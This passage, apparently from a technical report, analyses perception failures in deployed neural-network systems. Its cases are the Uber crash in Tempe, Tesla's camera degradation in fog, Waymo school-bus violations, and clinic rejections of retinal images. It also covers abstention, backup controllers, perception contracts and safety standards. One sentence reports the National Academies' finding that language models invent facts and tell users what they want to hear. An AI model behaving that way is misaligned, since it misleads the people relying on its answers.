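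A network that does well in the laboratory can also have problems in use that have little to do with its accuracy. Beede, Baylor and colleagues described such problems in 2020 in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They watched nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand use a network, built by Google, that detected diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina about as well as specialists. Patients at these clinics had often waited weeks for a specialist to read their photographs.

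The network rejected poor-quality images to avoid giving unreliable grades. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Many clinics couldn't properly darken the rooms where they took the photographs, and nurses were frustrated when the system rejected slightly blurred images that they thought they could read themselves. Patients whose images were rejected were told to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes. Grading also required an internet connection. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

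Abstention is meant to make a network safer, and it probably prevented some wrong answers here. But each refusal meant that a nurse had to take another photograph or a patient had to travel, and some nurses began discouraging patients from taking part. The engineers could have found the rate of rejected images in advance by collecting photographs from the clinics' own cameras and rooms, but no set of photographs would have revealed that patients would rather skip the screening than risk a trip to a distant hospital.

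## Investigations of perception failures on the road

Investigators can often work out how a particular failure happened, which crash rates don't show, from an automated car's log of what its sensors detected, how the software labelled it and what the software planned to do. Different faults need different remedies, and some faults don't involve a deep network.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras. It was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour, with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, got the car's data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019)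 sets out how the software labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
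| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her early enough, but the software never labelled her a pedestrian. That mistake alone need not have killed her, since a car should avoid hitting a bicycle too. The changing labels were a bigger problem, because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed.

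Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of a car's path and walks towards it at 1.4 metres a second. Half a second later, the person is 5.3 metres from the path. From those two positions, software can calculate that the person will reach the path in just under four seconds. If the software's label for the person changes in between, it has only the second position, which isn't enough to calculate a speed, and it treats the person as standing still.

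When a label lasted a little longer, the software made a different mistake by predicting that the woman would move alongside the car and not across its path. It did so because it assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane a preset path along that lane. It assigned no preset path to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still have predicted that she would cross if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian and measured her speed, but the NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

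At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away. Uber limited automatic braking to $a = 7$ metres per second squared and let it build up at no more than $j = 5$ metres per second cubed, so full braking took $t = a/j = 1.4$ seconds to arrive. From a speed $v$ of 20 metres a second, the stopping distance was

$$vt - \frac{jt^3}{6} + \frac{(v - jt^2/2)^2}{2a} \approx 25.7 + 16.3 = 42 \text{ metres}$$

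The car could therefore have stopped with more than 30 metres to spare. It still had just enough room to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first labelled her a bicycle and she was about 48 metres away.

The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. For the next second, it neither braked nor warned the operator. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to reduce a crash's severity. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour.

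Two other safeguards failed. One was the Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was on, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked, but even a much less reliable backup would have been worth having.

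The operator was the other safeguard. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

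Of the three limits, prior knowledge is the most relevant to the crash, although the problem was a bad assumption that engineers had built in rather than a lack of built-in knowledge. Opacity made little difference to the investigation. The NTSB could identify the dangerous part of the design without knowing why the system classified the same woman as a vehicle at one moment and an unknown object at the next. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, which makes an unstable classifier much less dangerous even if nobody can explain it.

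The crash also shows how little can be learned from a test record about a rare situation. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, the company recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode across its test sites, none of which involved a car hitting a pedestrian. An engineer could have found the missing expectation much sooner by reading the design and asking what the car would do if someone crossed mid-block.

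### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Since 2021 Tesla has relied on cameras alone to detect objects, without radar. Low sun, fog or dust can severely degrade the cameras' images. In March 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an engineering analysis of this problem (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

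NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, defines the alleged defect as the system's failure to detect that it is in a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. The alleged defect is not the poor visibility itself, which affects any camera in thick fog.

An empty result from a blinded camera can look the same as one from a clear road. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stationary car is ahead, so the odds are 1 to 99. In clear air, a network might detect 99 of every 100 such cars, so if it reports nothing, the odds fall to about 1 to 9,900. In fog, it might detect only 20 of every 100, so the same result lowers the odds only to about 1 to 124. Software that treats the fog result like the clear-air result underestimates the risk by a factor of about 80.

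NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD's ability to detect hazards, or that they were responsible for stepping in. This concern is a reason for the investigation, and the agency has not yet confirmed it. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise. If the system needed two seconds to recognise glare and issue a warning, and the driver needed two more to look up and brake, a car at 60 miles an hour would travel 107 metres before it began to slow.

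In the letter, NHTSA also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. The test results that NHTSA requested with the document would be stronger evidence than its suggestive title. NHTSA also asks whether an update that Tesla calls "direct photon count" reduces problems such as glare, and whether each car in the nine crashes had it.

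The analysis was apparently still open in early December 2026, and no recall had followed. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes further deaths in crashes where Tesla's driver-assistance systems were reportedly on. Because Tesla's crash reports contain redactions, it can't be assumed that these crashes had the same cause.

The Tesla case is closest to opacity, though it doesn't fit neatly under any of the three limits. Engineers can't tell from a network's weights whether a particular image still contains enough information for a reliable answer, so they need a separate runtime monitor to check. Some checks are simple, such as counting the pixels that the sun has turned completely white. Thin fog is harder to check for because contrast fades gradually, with no obvious point at which the monitor should raise an alarm. Drivers may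 learn to ignore a monitor that warns too often.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged stop sign. A learner driver can pick up the rule from a sentence or two. Waymo's driverless cars had software for stopping at school buses when the 2025 school year began, but they repeatedly broke the rule over the following months.

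The case that first drew regulators' attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached the right side of a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo replied that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that neither the lights nor the stop sign was visible from the car.

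If Waymo is right, the failure began with a blocked view, which no amount of training on clear pictures of stop arms would fix. A person who could not see the lights could still have used prior knowledge, because a school bus that has stopped while children get off very probably has its lights flashing. The remedy would be to have the car draw the same inference and wait.

Most of the known violations happened in Austin, where the school district (Austin ISD) has enforcement cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week.

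Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, attributes the problem to how the cars predicted and planned. Waymo had designed them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

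The rules that cars should stop for school buses and avoid blocking them are each sensible. The fault arose when a change to a third part of the design, prediction, made the second rule override the first. Fine-tuning can damage a network's old abilities in a similar way, but here a change to one part of a larger system disrupted how other parts worked together. Waymo doesn't say whether the new prediction method was a neural network, though that makes little difference to this fault. A test with a stationary bus, repeated after every software change, would have had a good chance of catching it.

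Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company sent out a correction that stops the cars from putting the second rule above the first. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but Waymo had already updated all of them, so the filing was mainly a formal acknowledgement of a safety defect. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the behaviour. It also said that a car driving past a bus could still detect and avoid a child.

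Outsiders can't easily check Waymo's explanation, because different faults can look the same from the street. In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the Austin school district's transport, said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A car would do that if its software registered it as blocking the bus, as Waymo says, or if its perception system misclassified the stop arm as an ordinary stop sign, where drivers stop and then go. Hafezizadeh also said that some cars didn't stop at all before reaching the bus. Waymo's explanation covers cars that were stopping or had stopped, so it doesn't obviously account for these.

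### Attempts to teach the rule

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to announce the fix. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) also reported these five as a sign that the fix wasn't working. They are weak evidence of that, because the rollout only began on 5 November. The latest violation the district had found by 20 November took place on the 14th, three days before the last cars received the update.

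Later violations are much stronger evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different makers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. A Waymo statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Hafezizadeh said that the district recorded another two or three violations afterwards, and by mid-January its total had reached 24.

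Four hours in a parking lot unsurprisingly failed to solve the problem. Pictures of lights can help a network recognise an active bus, but they can't correct a planner that drives on after the network has recognised one. A parking lot also lacks much of what makes the task hard, such as other traffic, several lanes and vehicles that block the view. Still, Waymo's interest in light patterns suggests that its engineers thought perception needed work as well as planning.

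NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, on 12 January 2026, in which an empty Waymo met a school bus on an undivided road in Austin. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

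The car had performed well up to that point. It had stopped, and its software had referred an uncertain case to a worker. The worker made the immediate error, but Waymo designed a system in which one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

A calculation with assumed numbers shows why that was a poor design. Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that the signals are active, and workers answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", there is still a 5% chance that the signals are active. If passing a bus with active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should stay put whenever that chance exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. It should therefore keep waiting, ask a second worker, or look again, and a stationary car has time to do all three.

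The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause. In the meantime, the record allows a rough separation of the faults:

| Incidents | Best available explanation | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, September 2025 | Waymo says the car couldn't see the signals | Perception, and too little caution |
| Austin, September to November 2025 | The car calculated that it was blocking the bus | Prediction and planning |
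| Austin, cars that never stopped | None published | Unknown, possibly perception |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | A remote worker gave the wrong answer | Uncertain perception, then human error |

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Coglianese reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished updating its cars. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March, according to the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query can lead to another recall, but it is not itself a finding.

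Critics of deep networks can fairly cite the school bus case as evidence of limited adaptability. Waymo is well funded and can update every car in its fleet within two weeks, yet for at least several months its cars did not reliably obey one clearly written rule. The case is weaker evidence about deep networks in particular, because the only cause Waymo has explained in detail was a conflict between two driving rules, which engineers could also have created in software without a neural network.

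### Closed construction zones

In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because its cars might drive into a closed construction zone on a freeway. According to NHTSA's recall notice (26E035), a car could then continue through the zone at speed, which raises the risk of a crash.

Waymo didn't have a fix ready, so it restricted freeway driving while it worked on one. The planned update is meant to make the cars detect when they are in a construction zone and avoid entering one. This suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem, though a car can also detect cones and barriers and still plan a route through them.

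Construction zones are a good test of both prior knowledge and adaptability. They change the layout of a road, sometimes overnight, so a car that relies on a detailed map can make mistakes. Their arrangements of cones, signs and barriers also vary so much that a collection of training images will miss many of them. Waymo's temporary measure avoided both problems by narrowing the operational domain. A company can do this much faster than it can retrain and retest a network, but it makes the service less useful. It also works only if the company can say in advance where the dangerous situations occur. Waymo could keep its cars off freeways, but keeping them away from school buses would have been harder, because the buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city.

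The Austin district proposed the nearest equivalent, suspending service from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. It would have been reasonable to accept a temporary suspension near schools, since the district was still recording violations after two announcements of a fix.

### Why the cases don't give rates

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their files don't record the times a car handled the same situation properly. One well-documented case can still establish that a fault exists, and can suggest that it is widespread, because every car in a fleet runs much the same software. After the Atlanta incident, NHTSA had only a single media report, but because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency inferred that similar earlier incidents were likely.

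The number of recorded cases of a fault depends heavily on who looks for them, so it may not show how often the fault occurs. The Austin school district found the violations by reviewing video from its buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that there are probably many more in places where buses carry no such cameras. This is plausible, so a low count from another city is weak evidence of how the cars behave there.

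Violation counts are easy to misread even where the cameras are good. The district recorded 19 violations by 20 November, about 1.5 a week, and five more by mid-January, a period with roughly six weeks of school. At the old rate, the expected number was nine. Even with no improvement, chance would produce five or fewer about 12% of the time, so the lower count may not reflect an improvement.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is compatible with a large improvement. Suppose the cars illegally passed 1.5 buses a week for nine weeks before the fix and 0.6 a week for 30 school weeks after it. That makes about 14 violations before the fix and 18 after, so most would have come after it even though the weekly rate fell by 60%. A growing fleet would further increase the share that came after the fix. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders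 cannot do this calculation with the real figures.

Waymo told Axios that its update made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true, since human drivers often pass stopped buses illegally too. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. At 1.5 a week over a 36-week school year, Waymo's cars would account for 54 of them, or about one in 130. Even before the update, they broke the rule less often than the average driver if they made up more than one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin, and more often if they made up a smaller share. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped buses its cars meet and how many they pass.

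The same gap exists in the Tesla case. Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars could reflect a very rare fault or a common one that seldom leads to a crash, and the count would not include cases where drivers took over in time. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla for the miles its cars drove each month in each driving mode since July 2024. To learn how dangerous fog is, it would also need to know how many of those miles were in fog.

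## What engineers, standards and regulators ask for

Engineers and regulators have to decide whether a system is safe enough before a company puts its cars on the road, when there are no crash records or investigations yet. They therefore rely partly on expert judgement. Experts can assess questions that nobody has tested, but the reliability of their judgement depends on who they are and how they reached it.

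### The National Academies' findings

The 2025 National Academies report is a consensus study. A committee chaired by George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed on findings after briefings from outside specialists, including Missy Cummings and Phil Koopman, who work on the safety of driverless cars, and researchers from Bosch and the AI company Anthropic. A consensus study shows what a varied group of experts can accept, but it doesn't measure how often networks fail. Its findings may also be vaguer than what individual members believe, because everyone has to agree to them.

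The committee found that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards for two reasons. They rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and that the researchers have looked almost entirely at components in isolation. It wants research on four properties:

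| Property | What it would mean for a network |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty quantification | When it reports low uncertainty about an input, its answer is very likely to be right |
| Traceability and explanation | Engineers can trace an error to the training data or to conditions outside the operational domain |
| Competence modelling | It detects inputs it never learned to handle, such as an X-ray showing a new disease |
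| Robustness | It stays accurate under a known range of disturbances |

The committee wants explanations that help engineers find the cause of an error. Good records of the training data might provide much of this, but a heat map beside a diagnosis would provide little. The committee's list includes neither built-in prior knowledge nor adaptability, though it describes an "outer loop" in which engineers detect something new on the road, collect data about it and retrain the network.

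The committee judged that foundation models fall short of safety standards partly because their errors are hard to trace. It also pointed out that language models invent facts, tell users what they seem to want to hear, and can be deliberately manipulated. The first two faults matter less for a pedestrian detector, which does not converse with users. The report covers knowledge and practice up to the end of 2024, before SAM 3 and DINOv3 appeared, so its judgement of performance is partly out of date, but its objection about tracing errors still applies.

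The committee wants manufacturers to demonstrate safety before broad use, rather than leaving regulators to investigate after accidents. One of its ideas is a driving test in which a car shows a set of skills to a qualified observer in varied light and weather. Experts would keep changing the scenarios so that companies couldn't design a car just to pass. Such a test would be good at catching bad systems, but a car that passes 300 scenarios without a failure has shown only that it fails in fewer than one in 100 scenarios.

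This proposal is also hard to reconcile with how rarely harm occurs. Kalra and Paddock's calculation implies that evidence about deaths requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving, which only broad use can supply. A regulator could resolve this by allowing release in stages, each small enough to limit the harm if the earlier evidence was misleading.

### What perception teams report

Requirements debt is a backlog of missing, ambiguous or outdated requirements. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025, focusing on the Swedish car industry.

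If a carmaker fits a lidar with a longer range, engineers should recalibrate the software that combines the sensors, rewrite the requirements and repeat the tests. If they postpone this work, the documents no longer match the car. Saeeda and Abraham describe similar backlogs after retraining, because the network's behaviour changes faster than anyone updates its specification. One interviewee said that European crash-safety tests, once common to all countries, are now being "fine-tuned for each and every country", which increases the number of versions a team has to track.

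A machine-learning engineer said that a new version can do worse at something only if it improves something more important. This is a reasonable rule for average accuracy, but a safety engineer would also ask who is affected by the worse performance. The rule could allow an update that detects cars slightly better but wheelchair users slightly worse.

The study is good evidence that requirements keep changing, but weaker evidence that the changes have left cars untested, because many of the published quotations describe new technology rather than missed checks. Waymo's school-bus recall is a better-documented case, in which a new prediction method interfered with an older rule about buses.

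Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch refined their list of fourteen safety concerns through discussions with other safety experts. They sort the concerns into four groups: the open world, the data, the characteristics of networks, and how engineers evaluate networks. The open-world and evaluation concerns apply to any component of an automated car, so replacing the network with a human-readable program would leave many of the concerns in place.

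### How three researchers rated the hazards

Pavlitska and colleagues tried to rank the limits by risk. They used two standard procedures from the car industry. One rates a hazard by its severity, by how often the situation arises and by whether a driver could regain control. The other assumes that an attacker is exploiting the weakness, and rates the impact and how feasible the attack is. These are their results from the second procedure for the limits closest to the three in dispute:

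| Limit | Hazard | Feasibility of an attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The car misses an object in unfamiliar conditions | Medium | High |
| Explainability | Engineers can't find a fault, so it stays hidden | Medium | Medium |
| Plausibility | An impossible detection triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Low, if a monitor checks for it | Medium |

For accidents without an attacker, they thought lack of plausibility had a relatively low impact. They also thought a driver might be able to regain control after an implausible detection, but would be unaware of a fault that engineers had failed to find.

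All these ratings are the three authors' own judgement, as they acknowledge, and they suggest that later work could use incident data or a larger group of experts. Ranking unfamiliar conditions first is consistent with the experiments on changed backgrounds and new hospitals. The lower rating for plausibility is harder to accept as a rating of prior knowledge in general. The Uber crash in Tempe involved a false assumption about where pedestrians cross, which a check for floating people would not have caught.

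### Abstention

A system can be safer than its network if something else takes over when the network is likely to be wrong. The simplest arrangement is abstention, with a person as the fallback. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{inputs answered}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{selective error} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{inputs answered}}$$

Suppose a network reads 10,000 scans and gets 300 wrong, an error rate of 3%. Sorting the scans by the network's confidence gives this (invented) result:

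| Confidence | Scans | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 7,000 | 7 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 43 |
| Below 0.90 | 1,000 | 250 |

If the network abstains when its confidence is below 0.90, its coverage is 90% and its selective error falls to 50 in 9,000, or 0.56%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers coverage to 70% and selective error to 0.1%.

Patients' outcomes also depend on how well doctors read the scans the network refers to them. Suppose doctors get 10% of the hardest 1,000 wrong and 2% of the middle 2,000. With the lower threshold, doctors read only the hardest 1,000, and they and the network together make 50 + 100 = 150 errors, half as many as the network alone. With the higher threshold, doctors also read the middle 2,000, and the total is 7 + 40 + 100 = 147. The doctors would read 2,000 more scans to prevent three errors, even though the network's own error rate is more than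 five times lower with the higher threshold.

In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2026) report reducing the error to 0% while rejecting around 10% of inputs. They add an extra output to a trained network and train it to recognise doubtful cases, using examples the network got wrong. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be above zero even with no errors on the test set. The extra output also learns from mistakes on familiar data, which may not resemble the mistakes the network will make at a new hospital.

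Abstention is harder to use in a car than in medicine, where a doctor can review the cases a network rejects. A network that processes 30 images a second and rejects a tenth of them abstains three times a second, and the car must respond each time by slowing down or relying on another sensor.

### Novelty detection

A network can give a wrong answer with high confidence when an input is unlike its training data, so engineers also try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. A typical detector measures how far the network's internal features for an input are from those for the training images, and raises an alarm when the distance is large.

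One difficulty in detecting unfamiliar images is false alarms. Suppose one image in 10,000 shows something new, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary images. In a million images, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. At 30 images a second, that is a false alarm about every three seconds. Requiring several alarms in a row would help less than it might seem, because successive images look alike.

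The other, more basic difficulty is that novelty detection works only if the training data vary in all the important ways that new things will, and the National Academies committee says that nobody can check this before deployment. If a network has learned no feature that distinguishes a scooter from a pair of legs, a scooter rider's features will look like a pedestrian's, and the detector will not flag the rider. Foundation models may help because they have learned from much more varied images. Collecting data to test the detector is also difficult, because it is hard to anticipate how novelty will arise.

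A blinded camera should be easier to recognise than a new kind of object, but NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's cars reliably recognise even a blinded camera.

### A simple backup that can take over

The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered a design called Simplex, in which a complicated controller does the work and a simple one, which engineers can verify, takes over when the system approaches danger. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, apply this idea to perception. Their backup uses lidar and geometry to detect that an obstacle exists, without classifying it. For a given sensor, they can guarantee detection of an obstacle at distance $x$ if its height $y$ satisfies

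$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the settings of the program.

Suppose $k = 0.01$ and $b = 0.2$ metres. The backup is certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall from 30 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to about 16 metres per second, or 58 kilometres per hour. Below that speed, the car will stop for the obstacle even if the network misses it.

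This avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian in pixels, because the car only has to detect that something is there. But it also causes needless braking. An earlier version treated every obstacle in view as if it were in the car's path. In the new version, the backup uses the network's estimate of the lane markings, so the car brakes hard only for obstacles in its own lane and eases off the accelerator for those in the next lane.

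Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Earlier backup | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Backup using lane estimates | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation, the backup reported the obstacle to the route planner instead of braking immediately, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

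The guarantee assumes that all sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away from the car. The simulated roads were also dry, sunny and free of traffic. The guarantee would not have covered the woman in Tempe, because she was walking across the car's path, although a backup that ignored labels might still have braked for her.

Using the lane estimate adds a weakness. Let $f_1$ be the chance that a lane error causes a crash by itself, $f_2$ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and $f_3$ the chance that a lane error misleads the backup. When the network gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the chance of a crash is $f_1$ with the earlier backup and

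$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

with the new one. If $f_1 = 0.1$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $f_3 = 0.5$, it rises from 10% to about 50%, compared with 91% for the network alone.

Bansal and colleagues place this case outside their guarantee and treat lane detection as independent of obstacle detection, since neither uses the other's output. This is a weak form of independence, because in their test one network produced both estimates from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or fog could easily spoil both. They argue, fairly, that a car with wrong lane estimates is unsafe anyway. But drifting slightly out of a lane is usually less dangerous than ignoring a person in it, so the earlier version is the better backup for safety.

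### Perception contracts

A perception contract takes a different approach and puts limits on the network's errors. Let $x$ be the true situation, such as the distance to the car ahead, and $e$ the conditions, such as fog. The contract $M(x)$ is a set of outputs that must include whatever the network $h$ reports:

$$h(x,e) \in M(x)$$

Engineers then check that the car stays safe for every output in the set.

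The true situation $x$ is unknown while a car is driving, so Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the contract in reverse to find every $x$ that could have produced the network's output. The car then acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if the network's output puts another vehicle 30 metres ahead, and the true distance could be anything from 18 to 42 metres, the car acts as if the distance were 18 metres.

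They tested this in 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Every scenario ended safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather did with two ordinary networks. With the correction, 33 of the other 45 also ended safely, and safe journeys took on average only 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The researchers chose extreme fog and rain, so the failure rate in these tests can't be used to estimate how often such networks fail on real roads.

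In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true situation lay outside the set. Miao and colleagues had to use another neural network to learn the contract from about 5,000 examples, and it held 91.2% of the time on new data. Their proof that the car stays safe assumes that the contract always holds. The method is useful because it narrows a question about the whole car to one about the size of the perception network's errors, but someone still has to answer that question by testing.

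### What the rules require

Two standards cover most of carmakers' safety work. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken component, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that companies need both, because a component in ISO 26262's lowest category can still create a safety risk if it relies on AI.

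Most errors by a deep network fall under ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues illustrate its reasoning with a new kind of stop sign. A network that was never trained on this sign may not recognise it, and the car may not stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, there is no hazard. The standard requires companies to show that the remaining risk from unknown situations is acceptable, and to keep monitoring for new risks after release.

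According to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither standard explicitly mentions deep networks. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, does mention them and recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness tests. One of their tables dates it to 2022, but their reference list correctly gives 2024. The American standard UL 4600 requires a company to justify its safety claims rigorously, and names problems specific to networks, such as inputs altered to fool them.

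These car standards rely mainly on demonstrated performance and a sound argument. European law and aviation guidance put more weight on explanation. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It also requires accuracy, robustness and human oversight, and the overseers have to be aware of automation bias. The Act does not require an interpretable model in Rudin's sense. A hospital might try to comply by displaying heat maps, but the trials with doctors suggest these would be a poor safeguard.

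The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices, were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. For cars, the Act applies mostly through the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning distinguishes explanations for engineers and investigators from explanations for people using a system in operation. A pilot has only seconds to decide whether to trust a network's output, while an engineer has weeks to study why it missed a runway. The same distinction would be useful for cars and hospitals. The guidance also calls for evidence about the data and the training process.

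UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, is closer to a driving test, since a car must pass standard sets of scenarios to be approved. The National Academies committee cites it as a precedent for its own proposal. The draft text of broader UN rules on automated driving combines tests with a safety case, checks on how the company manages safety, and reports on vehicles in service. This combination suits networks better than tests alone, because no list of scenarios can include everything a car might meet on an open road.

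The US aviation regulator usually takes part early in development, while NHTSA more often becomes involved near the end. Early involvement is especially useful for a neural network, because the choice of training data and labels is much harder to change later.

Most safety rules require companies to control changes and retest after each one, which makes frequent retraining expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration partly solves this for medical devices with the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, which speeds up approval, but it must still do the testing. A plan might allow retraining for a new make of scanner if the network still finds enough tumours in a fixed test set.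 It would not cover using the network for a different disease.

The rules cover prior knowledge least. Engineers may build knowledge of anatomy or traffic law into a network, check its outputs against that knowledge afterwards, or do neither, as long as the result is safe enough.

### A safety case for one pedestrian detector

A safety case brings such evidence together in one argument for a stated use. Gauerhof, in a thesis on a network for detecting pedestrians, argues that a comprehensive safety argument needs both a specification of the required properties and evidence about how engineers achieved them. Consider a driverless shuttle that runs by day on a fixed route through a town, at up to 30 kilometres an hour. Its safety case might contain these parts:

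| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The operational domain is clear | A list of roads, hours and weather, and an automatic stop outside them | Roadworks, or a new kind of road user |
| The labels cover everyone at risk | Written rules for wheelchairs, scooters and people lying down, with a checked sample | Labellers who disagree |
| The network rarely misses anyone | Tests for each group of people, with no misses | Test images that differ from the route |
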